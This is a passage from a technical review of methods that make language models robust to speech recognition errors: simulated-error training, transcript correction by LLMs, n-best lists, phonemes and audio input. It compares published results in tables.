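A change of recogniser does not always make an ordinary simulator ineffective. When Cui and colleagues translated conversations into Chinese, their generator recovered a larger share of the loss with a second recogniser than with the first. *CHSER* (2025) trained a small language model to correct one Whisper version's transcripts of children's speech. The same model reduced the WER of three other recognisers, two of them versions of Whisper and one with a different design, by 9% to 13.3%. Recognisers evidently share many errors, and the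 effect of a mismatch depends on the task as well as the systems.

Training on simulated errors can help even when they only broadly resemble the real ones. In *NoiseQA* (2021), BERT answered spoken questions best after training on simulated speech recognition errors, and machine-translated questions best after training on simulated translation errors. For real typing errors, though, training on speech recognition errors worked better than training on simulated typing errors.

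### The cost on correct text

Training BERT on errors from Jung and colleagues' simulator lowered its accuracy on correct text from 90.00% to 86.00% on QNLI and from 78.57% to 60.71% on RTE. These losses can outweigh the gains on noisy input. On QNLI, the model gained 6.7 points in the loudest noise and lost 4 on correct text, so in a mix of the two, training raises overall accuracy only if more than about 37% of the inputs are that noisy. At the lowest noise level, the model gained only 1.1 points, which raises this threshold to 78%. On RTE at that level, accuracy fell from 60.71% to 60.12%.

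A company could keep the original model for typed requests and use the retrained one only for speech, but the retrained model's worse performance on correct text would still affect many spoken requests, because a good recogniser transcribes many utterances perfectly. As recognisers improve, this problem affects a growing share of spoken requests, and fewer benefit from the retraining.

After training with the new simulator, accuracy on RTE hardly depended on the noise, ranging only from 56.55% in the loudest recordings to 60.71% on correct text. A model that made little use of the text and favoured the more common answer would show the same pattern as a robust one. RTE has only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. The original model's 45.84% in loud noise was below that and therefore easy to improve on. The test may also be very small, since 78.57% and 60.71%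 are exactly what 22 and 17 right answers out of 28 would give.

A mismatched recogniser cannot explain the drop in the RTE score, because the matched generator lowered it to the same 60.71%. A more likely cause is that errors change the right answer while the label stays the same. Whether one statement follows from another can depend on a single word, and at an error rate of 15%, only about 4% of 20-word texts contain no errors. A film review usually has several signs of the writer's opinion, and the score on film reviews fell by only two points. Jung and colleagues also describe converting the training text into noisy text rather than adding noisy copies to it. If they left out the original text, that would also explain part of the drop.

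In other experiments, the effect on correct text ranged from a change of less than a point, for Cui and colleagues' translation models, to a loss of almost ten points, for the largest DSTC11 model. The size of the loss depends partly on how well the downstream model can distinguish transcripts containing errors from correct text. Nechaev, Ruan and Kiss (2021) studied this at Amazon's Alexa in *Towards NLU Model Robustness to ASR Errors at Scale*. They added the recogniser's transcripts, with the labels unchanged, to the training data for models that sort requests by domain, such as shopping or weather. A simple classifier based on word counts then made 3.9% fewer errors on transcripts but 14.1% more on reference texts. The most complex of their five networks made 7.5% fewer errors on transcripts and 0.6% fewer on reference texts. These percentages are relative to the same model trained without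 the added transcripts.

Both effects were smaller in data from the following year, when Alexa's recogniser had a much lower WER. The word-count classifier made only 0.7% more errors on reference texts, and the most complex network's gain on transcripts fell from 7.5% to 3.4%. The defence therefore helps less when the recogniser is better.

A copied label can also become wrong, as when the recogniser turns "bye iphone" into "buy a phone". Nechaev and colleagues tried several ways to limit the damage. The simplest was to discard transcripts that the recogniser had scored at 0.2 or less for confidence. On three sample domains, this raised the gain on reference texts from 0.6% to 1.3% and left the gain on transcripts at 2.8%.

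They also changed what the training rewards. The usual training objective adds up a model's errors on the reference text and on the transcript. Theirs adds a penalty if the model's predictions for the two versions differ:

loss = 0.35 × (error on reference text + error on transcript) + 0.3 × difference between the predictions

This reduced domain errors by a further 0.6% on reference texts and 0.8% on transcripts, compared with just adding transcripts. A third method used several copies of one layer of the network, each applied only to inputs above a certain confidence score. Reference texts pass through every copy and low-confidence transcripts through only a few, so some copies learn almost entirely from reliable text. This method reduced domain errors by a further 3.9% on reference texts and 2.0% on transcripts. Text-only simulators do not supply confidence scores, so developers using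 them would need a substitute, such as how different the altered sentence sounds from the original.

### Updates and new accents

Companies update their recognisers regularly, and each update changes the errors. Nechaev and colleagues compared transcripts from two releases of Alexa's recogniser about half a year apart. They added one set or both to the training data, then tested the domain classifier on transcripts from the newer release. The table shows the change in error rate for the three sample domains together, compared with training without any added transcripts. Negative numbers mean fewer errors.

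| Transcripts added in training | Reference texts | Newer release's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Older release | −0.04% | −1.96% |
| Newer release | −0.57% | −2.78% |
| Both releases | +1.00% | −1.81% |

On these domains, the older transcripts still gave about 70% of the benefit of the newer ones. Across all of Alexa's domains, however, a classifier trained on the older transcripts did worse on the newer release's transcripts than one without such training. Combining the releases gave the smallest gain on transcripts and was the only option that increased errors on reference texts. Nechaev and colleagues recommend replacing the transcripts periodically.

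These were real transcripts, but a simulator that learnt from the older release would reproduce the same outdated errors. The simulator is at least easier to update, because a developer can run the new recogniser on the old recordings, count its confusions and generate new training text without labelling any new requests. The downstream model still needs retraining each time, and a company that buys speech recognition from a supplier may not know when the recogniser has changed.

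A new group of users can change the errors even when the recogniser stays the same. Sidiropoulos and colleagues trained a passage search model on the errors of a synthetic American voice. Its accuracy was 8.5 points lower with a synthetic Indian voice than with the American one. The WER was also higher, at 24.8% against 20.7%, but that difference seems too small to account for the whole drop. Without such training, the model lost about 1.2 points of accuracy for each point of WER with the American voice. At that rate, four more points of WER would lower accuracy by about 5 points. The rest of the drop may come from errors that the model had not seen in training, or from errors that fell on more important words.

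Sidiropoulos and colleagues doubt that adding simulated errors for each accent is a practical remedy, because synthetic voices cover few accents and, in the extreme, every speaker would need a separate system. The method also needs a lot of data. With 400 noisy questions in training, the search model's success rate with the American voice rose from 41.9% to 44.3%. It reached 48.7% with 4,000 and 54.8% with 40,000.

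Rules based on sound may not help either. Jung and colleagues' simulator uses the standard pronunciation of each word, and they acknowledge that a dialect or accent can lead to errors that do not sound like it. Tay and colleagues found that the robustness of current recognisers does not carry over from one language or recording condition to the next, so developers cannot assume that a recogniser that copes with one accent or type of noise will cope with another.

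### Retraining large language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from models much smaller than those behind current assistants. Hu and colleagues, who built the HIVE test of dictated and typed questions, tried to retrain Llama-3.1-8B to cope with spoken wording. They used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers. They had the model answer the original questions, kept only the correct answers, and trained it to give the same answers to altered versions of those questions.

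Hu and colleagues trained the model with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In the strong setting, they added more parameters and let them change faster. In the weak setting, they added fewer, changed them slowly and went through the data once. They tested the model on versions of the questions that it had not seen in training.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Original questions | Conversational wording | Formal spoken wording |
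|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| Strong | 58.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Weak | 60.3% | 56.5% | 58.5% |

The strong setting closed the gap between written and conversational questions mainly by lowering the score on written ones, which fell by 2.9 points while the score on conversational ones rose by 1.1. The weak setting did less harm but recovered none of the accuracy lost to conversational wording. Adding a penalty for attending to fillers made no difference, and neither did pulling the model's internal representation of an altered question towards that of the original. Every version of the training also lowered accuracy on formal spoken wording, which had caused almost no loss before the training.

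Hu and colleagues conclude that light retraining cannot remove the harm. Their experiment does not support so general a conclusion, because they tried only a few settings on one model. They also trained the model only on questions it could already answer in written form, so it gained no new knowledge of the tasks. Most importantly here, the altered inputs were questions that a language model had reworded, with no recognition errors, so the experiment did not test training on misheard words.

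Binici and colleagues got better results with the same kind of light training. They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on 1,000 artificial doctor-patient conversations, then tested them on transcripts of the acted consultations. The table gives the F1 for medical terms, which compares the terms in each summary with those in a reference summary.

| Training conversations | Llama 3 8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
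|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.90 | 20.77 | 21.30 |
| Correct text only | 20.42 | 16.76 | 21.21 |
| With one noisy version of each | 20.93 | 23.89 | 22.84 |
| With two noisy versions | 22.84 | 24.17 | 22.48 |
| With three noisy versions | 22.51 | 22.11 | 20.96 |

The largest improvement the paper reports is 16%, Mistral's relative gain over the untrained model, or 3.4 points. More noise did not always help. Gemma did best when trained on one noisy version of each conversation, and when trained on three it scored lower than it had without training.

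Part of the gain must come from something other than robustness to errors. Without any training, Llama scored 22.11 when it summarised human transcripts of the consultations. After training with two noisy versions, it scored 22.84 on the recogniser's transcripts, so training raised its score by more than recognition errors had lowered it. The noisy versions also doubled, tripled or quadrupled the number of training examples, and Binici and colleagues did not try adding the same number of correct conversations instead. Training on correct text alone harmed Mistral so much that the noisy versions may have helped partly by preventing the model from memorising a small training set. Beneš and Burget suspected the same effect in their own experiment.

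Any of several differences between the two studies could explain their opposite results. Binici and colleagues changed individual words and matched the errors to the recogniser, whereas HIVE changed how whole questions were put together. The medical models also learnt a new task from reference summaries, while Llama in the HIVE experiment learnt only to repeat its own answers. A consultation often mentions a symptom several times, so the model may be able to work around an error, but an arithmetic problem usually states each fact once. Binici and colleagues also did not test the retrained models on correct transcripts, so their results would not show whether training had lowered those scores, as it did in the HIVE experiment.

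More recent work on large models has used real transcripts instead of simulated errors. *WARDEN* (2026) describes a language model that translates Wardaman, an endangered Aboriginal language of Australia. Its training data includes Whisper's output to prepare it for recognition errors. *Beyond Clean Text* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. Its models find words in Bangla news that signal an event, such as an arrest or a flood, and name the type of event. The researchers trained each model on newspaper sentences, either alone or with hand-labelled automatic transcripts of television news. The scores are macro-F1 on a scale of 100.

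| Model | Newspapers, trained on newspapers | Transcripts, trained on newspapers | Newspapers, trained on both | Transcripts, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 | 55.2 | 65.0 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.6 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 65.4 |
| BanglaBERT Large | 68.9 | 58.3 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| XLM-R Large | 70.6 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 69.3 |

Without training on transcripts, the two generative models, Llama and Gemma, scored only one or two points lower on transcripts than on newspapers, so there was little loss to recover. Adding transcripts to the training data raised their scores by 5 to 7 points on newspapers and 6 to 11 on transcripts, but much of that improvement probably came from having almost twice as many training sentences. The other two models, which are much smaller and work like BERT, scored 11 to 14 points lower on transcripts than on newspapers. Adding transcripts removed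 almost all of that gap without lowering their newspaper scores.

This result is more encouraging than most of those with simulated errors, but the conditions were favourable. People had labelled thousands of real transcripts, and the test transcripts came from the same television channels. The added sentences also taught the models television news vocabulary that the newspaper sentences did not fully cover, so the experiment cannot separate that benefit from practice with recognition errors. What BanglaBERT learnt was mostly specific to such transcripts. Its score on newspaper sentences with simulated typing errors rose only from 50.3 to 52.4.

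## Correcting the transcript or giving the model more than one transcript

Training on simulated or real errors changes the downstream model before it is deployed. While the system is running, a developer can also have a language model correct each transcript before the downstream model receives it, or give the downstream model more input, such as the recogniser's second- and third-ranked transcripts or the recording itself. A corrector that receives only the transcript has no more evidence about the speaker's words than the downstream model has, so it can fix only what it can infer from context and general knowledge. Extra input can contain words that are missing from the transcript.

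### Correction from a single transcript

A corrector receives the transcript with an instruction to fix recognition errors, and its output replaces the original. It can use grammar, the subject of the sentence and knowledge of which words sound alike. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) have the language model do this in steps. Given "Because he wanted to bread a new generation of bakers", the model identifies "bread" as suspect and writes down its pronunciation. It then lists similar-sounding candidates ("breed", "bled" and "brand") and chooses "breed" because it fits the sentence.

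The same reasoning can produce a fluent but wrong repair. Another transcript contains the phrase training people "to their hask capacity", and a language model changed "hask" to "task". The speaker probably said "highest", and "task" hides the error. Models given a simple prompt also corrected the speaker's grammar, continued the text, or replied to it. Given the transcript "where is the nist hotel", a model replied that it could not answer the question.

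In *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models*, Pulikodan and colleagues tested correction with a simple prompt on 21 combinations of recogniser and test set. GPT-4o-mini lowered the WER in all 13 cases where the WER started above 7%, and raised it in all 8 where it started lower. The table shows some of these cases.

| Speech | Recogniser | WER before | WER after |
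|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | wav2vec2, base | 20.33% | 12.38% |
| European Parliament | Whisper large | 18.96% | 18.46% |
| Read sentences | wav2vec2, base | 20.46% | 11.56% |
| Read sentences | Whisper large | 5.64% | 6.01% |
| Audiobooks | Whisper large | 4.41% | 5.20% |
| Audiobooks | wav2vec2, large | 2.76% | 4.33% |

The first two rows start from similar error rates, but correction helped wav2vec2 far more than Whisper. This is probably because Whisper has a strong internal language model, so its remaining errors tend to be plausible in context, while the wav2vec2 models rely more on sound and make misspellings that a language model can easily fix. Pulikodan and colleagues also found that correctors often failed on infrequent words, so errors in names and technical terms are among those they are least likely to repair.

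Fang and colleagues try to prevent harmful changes with two checks. The model first checks whether the transcript contains an error, and leaves it alone if not. After making a correction, the model checks that it followed every step, and restores the original if it didn't. With GPT-4o, this reduced the WER on audiobooks from 3.77% to 3.43%, and from 9.50% to 8.41% on a harder set. The first result is in the range where Pulikodan and colleagues' simple prompt did harm, but they used a different corrector and recogniser, so the checks may not explain the whole difference. The checks also don't stop every bad edit. On Mandarin recordings, substitutions fell from 4.95% to 3.56% of characters, but deletions rose from 0.13% to 0.32% and insertions from 0.09% to 0.18%.

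Correctors that reword a whole request are riskier, as the compressed questions in HIVE showed. Hu and colleagues advise developers of dictation software to remove hesitations sparingly and leave sentence structure unchanged.

### Correcting spoken questions about code

Havare and colleagues tested whether correction helps a downstream task. In a prompt written for programming questions, they told GPT-4o-mini to restore function names and symbols, and to look for technical terms that the recogniser had turned into ordinary words, such as "ask key" for "ASCII". They then repeated their code search with the corrected English questions.

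| Measure | Typed | Transcribed | Corrected | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right code in first five results | 92% | 87% | 90% | 60% |
| Right code in first ten results | 94% | 88% | 92% | 67% |
| Average of 1/rank, first ten | 87.5% | 81.7% | 84.0% | 40% |

The last measure gives full credit when the right code comes first, half when it comes second, and so on. Correction therefore restored the right code to the list more often than to first place. The losses were only five or six points, so the recovered shares are rough estimates.

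The results varied more in the Indian languages. For Hindi questions about Python code, correction reduced the WER from 61.4% to 13.5% on one test set. For Tamil, it increased the WER on several sets, for example from 50.2% to 68.1% for questions about PHP. The results also depended on which model made the corrections. When a Hindi speaker asked about a tool for checking software builds, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model changed "build" to "bootloader", a real computing term with an unrelated meaning. Havare and colleagues found only one of the three models they first compared, GPT-4o-mini, usable.

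### One model that corrects and classifies

A separate corrector has no information about which words the task depends on. In *Robust Unstructured Knowledge Access in Conversational Dialogue with ASR Errors*, Tam, Xu and colleagues instead train a single BERT model to repair errors and classify the request at the same time. The model is for a travel assistant, and it must detect whether a user is asking something that requires a search, such as whether a hotel has free wifi, and assign the question to one of 95 groups of similar questions.

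During training, their simulator changes letters in two randomly chosen words of a correct request. The model has to predict the original words as well as the right group, and the training minimises

loss = classification error + λ × correction error

The system does not need to write out a corrected transcript when it is in use. The correction task serves only to move the model's internal representation of a garbled word towards that of the right one. With λ set to zero, the model still trains on simulated errors but not on correcting them, so this version isolates the simulator's contribution.

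| Training | Detection, F1 | Right group chosen first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text only | 0.9433 | 0.7924 |
| Simulated errors, λ = 0 | 0.9714 | 0.8380 |
| Simulated errors, λ = 0.1 | 0.9714 | 0.8952 |
| Simulated errors, λ = 0.5 | 0.9904 | 0.9333 |
| Simulated errors, λ = 1 | 0.9411 | 0.9019 |

The simulator alone accounts for about 60% of the best gain in detection and a third of the gain in choosing the group, and learning to correct accounts for the rest. However, the test used half of a set of only 263 conversations, and the scores look like fractions of about 105 questions, so the simulator's contribution to choosing the group would be about four questions. When the complete system picked a specific document, the model trained on simulated errors without correction scored 0.7238, slightly below the 0.7358 of the model trained on correct text. Adding correction raised the score to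 0.7809.

The kind of simulator may also matter. Tam and colleagues initially simulated errors by replacing words with ones drawn from a table of confusions, and the right group came first only 81.18% of the time. They suggest that the table contained too few of the errors in the test. They give the same figure for the model without simulated errors on their development data, so it may be a mistake.

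Scores were lower in the official competition, which had 1,988 test conversations. The system reached an F1 of 0.877 for detection, and its first choice of group was right in 79% of cases. The previous competition's winner scored 0.769 and 69% on the same conversations, but the two systems also differed in ways other than their training on errors.

### The recogniser's other guesses

A recogniser scores many transcripts and normally outputs only the most probable one. An n-best list contains the top few, in order. A confusion network gives the alternatives for each position in the sentence. In one of Tam and colleagues' examples, a traveller asks "do they deliver food" and the recogniser outputs "do they delver food". The confusion network also contains "deliver", "over" and "lover" as alternatives to "delver". A downstream model that receives these alternatives can choose the right word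 instead of guessing it.

Text models take one sequence of words as input, so researchers have had to adapt confusion networks for them. *Jointly Encoding Word Confusion Network and Dialogue Context with BERT* (2020) lays the words out in a row and uses position markers to indicate which ones are alternatives for the same position. With a large language model, a developer can put the alternatives in the prompt, as *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning* (2024) does with confusion networks. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Exploiting ASR Uncertainty* (2023), a team at Apple explained n-best lists to a language model in the prompt and also fine-tuned it on them. Systems given the full list did better than those given only the top transcript at recognising keywords and at deciding whether someone was talking to the device.

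For many developers, n-best lists are more practical than confusion networks. *N-Best ASR Transformer* (2021) points out that customers of a commercial recogniser can often get an n-best list, whereas confusion networks require deeper access to the system.

An n-best list also helps a corrector. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) studied West Frisian, which has about 400,000 speakers in the north of the Netherlands. They gave GPT-5.1 the recogniser's five best transcripts of each sentence and asked for a corrected version. One speaker said "der wiene mar sa'n tweintich minsken" ("there were only about twenty people"). All five transcripts began with "de" instead of "der", and none contained "mar" (only), but GPT-5.1 restored both words.

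The researchers also tested for memorisation, a common flaw in such studies. Their main test set, Common Voice, takes much of its text from Wikipedia, so GPT-5.1 may have memorised the correct sentences in training. They therefore recorded four speakers reading text that was not public: 103 sentences from a storybook with no electronic version online and 100 sentences that a native speaker wrote for the study.

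| Method | WER, public text | WER, non-public text |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's first transcript | 13.5% | 21.1% |
| With a small Frisian language model | 12.1% | 19.2% |
| Best possible choice from the five | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| Correction by GPT-5.1 | 8.9% | 13.8% |

GPT-5.1 removed about a third of the errors from both sets, so memorised sentences cannot explain the gain. These are its best results across prompts with different numbers of examples, so they are slightly optimistic. It also did better than choosing perfectly from the five transcripts would have, so it must have inferred words that were in none of them. When it had to choose one of the five instead of writing its own version, the WER on the public set was 12.1%.

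Correction still introduced new errors, about one for every four it repaired on the public set and one for every five on the non-public set. It made 7.5% of the non-public sentences worse and 54.9% better. It was least reliable with extra words, sometimes adding one that the speaker had not said. Its performance depends heavily on how well the corrector knows the language. Qwen3-8B raised the WER on the public set, and after fine-tuning on Frisian it left 97.3% of the sentences unchanged. Hao and colleagues did not test a downstream task, so it is unclear how much harm the new errors would do.

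### Phonemes beside the words

*PhonemeBERT* (Sundararaman, Kumar and Vepa, 2021) gives a language model phonemes alongside the transcript. A second recogniser produces the phonemes from the audio, relying more on sound than on likely wording. The researchers train the language model to fill in hidden parts of both sequences. It can use the phonemes to work out a hidden word, and so learns how the written words sound.

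The test used noisy synthetic speech with word error rates of about 30%. The comparison model had the same kind of additional training on transcripts with errors, but without phonemes. Another version used phonemes derived from the transcript, so they repeated the transcript's errors and added no information about the audio. The table shows accuracy.

| Task | Correct text | Words only | Phonemes from the transcript | Phonemes from the audio |
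|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 56.60% | 44.52% | 46.24% | 46.74% |
| Type of question | 91.80% | 77.80% | 80.80% | 81.40% |
| Flight requests | 99.37% | 95.05% | 96.75% | 97.25% |

Giving the model phonemes from the audio recovered 18% to 51% of the loss that remained after training on errors. But at least three quarters of that gain also appeared when the phonemes came from the transcript. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from teaching the model which words sound alike, and little from restoring information the recogniser had lost.

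The gain was concentrated in the worst transcripts. For questions with a WER of 30% or more, accuracy at identifying the question type rose from 72.53% to 77.52%, but it fell slightly for questions with a WER between 10% and 20%. On real call-centre conversations, the F1 score for detecting customers' sentiment rose from 70.33 to 72.49 out of 100.

### Adding the audio itself

The recording contains everything the recogniser had to work with, so giving it to the downstream model should in principle allow the largest recovery. *Multimodal Audio-textual Architecture for Robust Spoken Language Understanding* (Avila, Rezagholizadeh and Xing, 2023) compares using the audio with training on simulated errors. One model classifies a spoken command from its transcript and another from the audio, and the system averages their predictions. The simulated errors randomly altered about a third of the words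 in 30% of the training sentences. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 with transcripts from CMU Sphinx, a weak open-source recogniser.

| Commands | Correct text | Transcript | Transcript, trained on random errors | Audio | Transcript and audio | Both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple household commands | 100.00 | 50.12 | 59.21 | 95.21 | 93.25 | 95.12 |
| Smart lights | 98.26 | 56.21 | 58.99 | 63.41 | 72.04 | 75.85 |
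| Home assistant | 86.38 | 30.91 | 31.70 | 50.05 | 52.01 | 54.23 |

Training on random errors recovered between 1% and 18% of the loss, while adding audio recovered between 38% and 86%. On two of the three sets, though, the audio model alone did about as well as the combined system, so the gain came mostly from bypassing a very poor transcript. With transcripts from Google's recogniser, adding audio brought no clear improvement. With correct text, adding audio lowered F1 by 1.6 to 4.2 points on the second and third sets. These results favour audio only when the recogniser is bad, and more realistic simulated errors might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

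Newer systems combine the two inputs inside one large model. Some speech translation models first write a transcript, then translate it with the audio still available. If the transcript is wrong, the model could in theory go back to the recording. Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025), in *Listening or Reading?*, tested whether this happens in a 7-billion-parameter model that translates English speech into six languages.

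They first estimated how much each part of the input influenced the translation by blocking the information from one part at a time. The audio contributed only about 2% of the total influence. They then replaced part of the transcript with fluent but unrelated words, so that "the crust is about 70 km thick" became "the sun shines about 70 km thick". Translation quality fell almost as fast with the audio available as without it, which indicates that the model relied mostly on its own transcript.

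Training on simulated errors largely fixed this. The researchers trained another version with similarly corrupted transcripts in a quarter of the examples, paired with the correct audio and translation. The audio's contribution rose to about 5%, and quality fell only slightly even when 30% of the words in the transcript were wrong. Translation of uncorrupted speech also improved a little, from 86.72 to 87.84 on a 100-point scale. The model could recover the missing words from the audio, which a text model trained on the same errors does not have. However, the test errors came from the same procedure as the training errors and did not sound like the words they replaced, so real misrecognitions may be harder to notice.

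Billa found a similar dependence on text in models that never write out a transcript. When the audio model Ultravox and its matching cascade both misjudged the topic of a news item, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Audio did not help much with emotion either, where tone of voice should matter. The strongest cascade identified the emotion in 51.8% of lines from a television comedy, compared with 30.2% to 43.6% for the three open audio models and 51.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

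### More time to reason

A developer can also leave the transcript as it is and let the downstream model reason for longer before it answers. Hu and colleagues tested this on 164 arithmetic problems from GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without a reasoning step. The table shows how many points the score fell with each alteration, compared with the original questions in the same mode.

| Alteration | Loss without reasoning | Loss with reasoning |
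|---|---|---|
| Letter replaced at random | 7.3 | none measurable |
| Letter replaced by a neighbouring key | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Fillers added | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Conversational wording | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Formal spoken wording | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Compressed into a short question | 27.0 | 33.5 |

Reasoning recovered most of the accuracy lost to typing errors but little of that lost to spoken wording. Each problem is worth 0.6 points, so small differences mean little. Reasoning still improved the answers to questions in spoken wording, because it raised the score on the original written questions from 78.7% to 88.4%. With reasoning, the model scored about 83% on questions in spoken wording, which is higher than its score on the originals without reasoning.

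Hu and colleagues propose that reasoning helps when the original tokens remain intact. That does not fit the first row well, since replacing letters breaks up tokens. A simpler explanation is that a misspelt word usually remains identifiable, while compression sometimes removes a fact needed to solve the problem. By the same logic, reasoning should help with misheard words when the rest of the sentence makes the intended word clear, though this experiment included no real misheard words.

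### Choosing between the defences

The options differ in how much time and computing resources they need each time someone speaks. Peyghan and colleagues compare five approaches to improving transcripts and rate correction as the least robust, with medium to high delay and memory use. The other entries in the table follow from how the methods work.

| Defence | Extra work for each request | What it needs from the recogniser | What it can address |
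|---|---|---|---|
| Training on simulated errors | None | Nothing, or sample transcripts | Unfamiliar errors |
| Correcting one transcript | A second model's output | The transcript | Errors that context reveals |
| Longer reasoning | More text to generate | The transcript | Errors that context reveals |
| N-best list | A longer input | Several transcripts | Words kept in a lower-ranked transcript |
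| Confusion network | A longer input | Its internal alternatives | Words kept as alternatives |
| Phonemes | A second, sound-based recogniser | The recording, not the recogniser | Confusions between similar sounds |
| Audio | A model that processes sound | The recording, not the recogniser | Anything audible, if the model uses it |

A separate corrector may be too slow for a voice agent that must answer within a second or so, but a few extra transcripts in the prompt add little delay. The corrector's delay is acceptable for summaries of recorded meetings. A developer who receives only one transcript from a supplier can't use the recogniser's alternatives, and must choose between training, correction and reasoning unless the recording is also available.

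When the recogniser is accurate, correcting every transcript is wasteful and can do more harm than good, as Pulikodan and colleagues' results show. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work that uses confidence scores to limit unnecessary changes. A system could send only low-confidence transcripts to the corrector, which would also avoid most of the extra computation. It would still miss mistakes that the recogniser made with high confidence, such as when it replaces a rare name with a more likely word.
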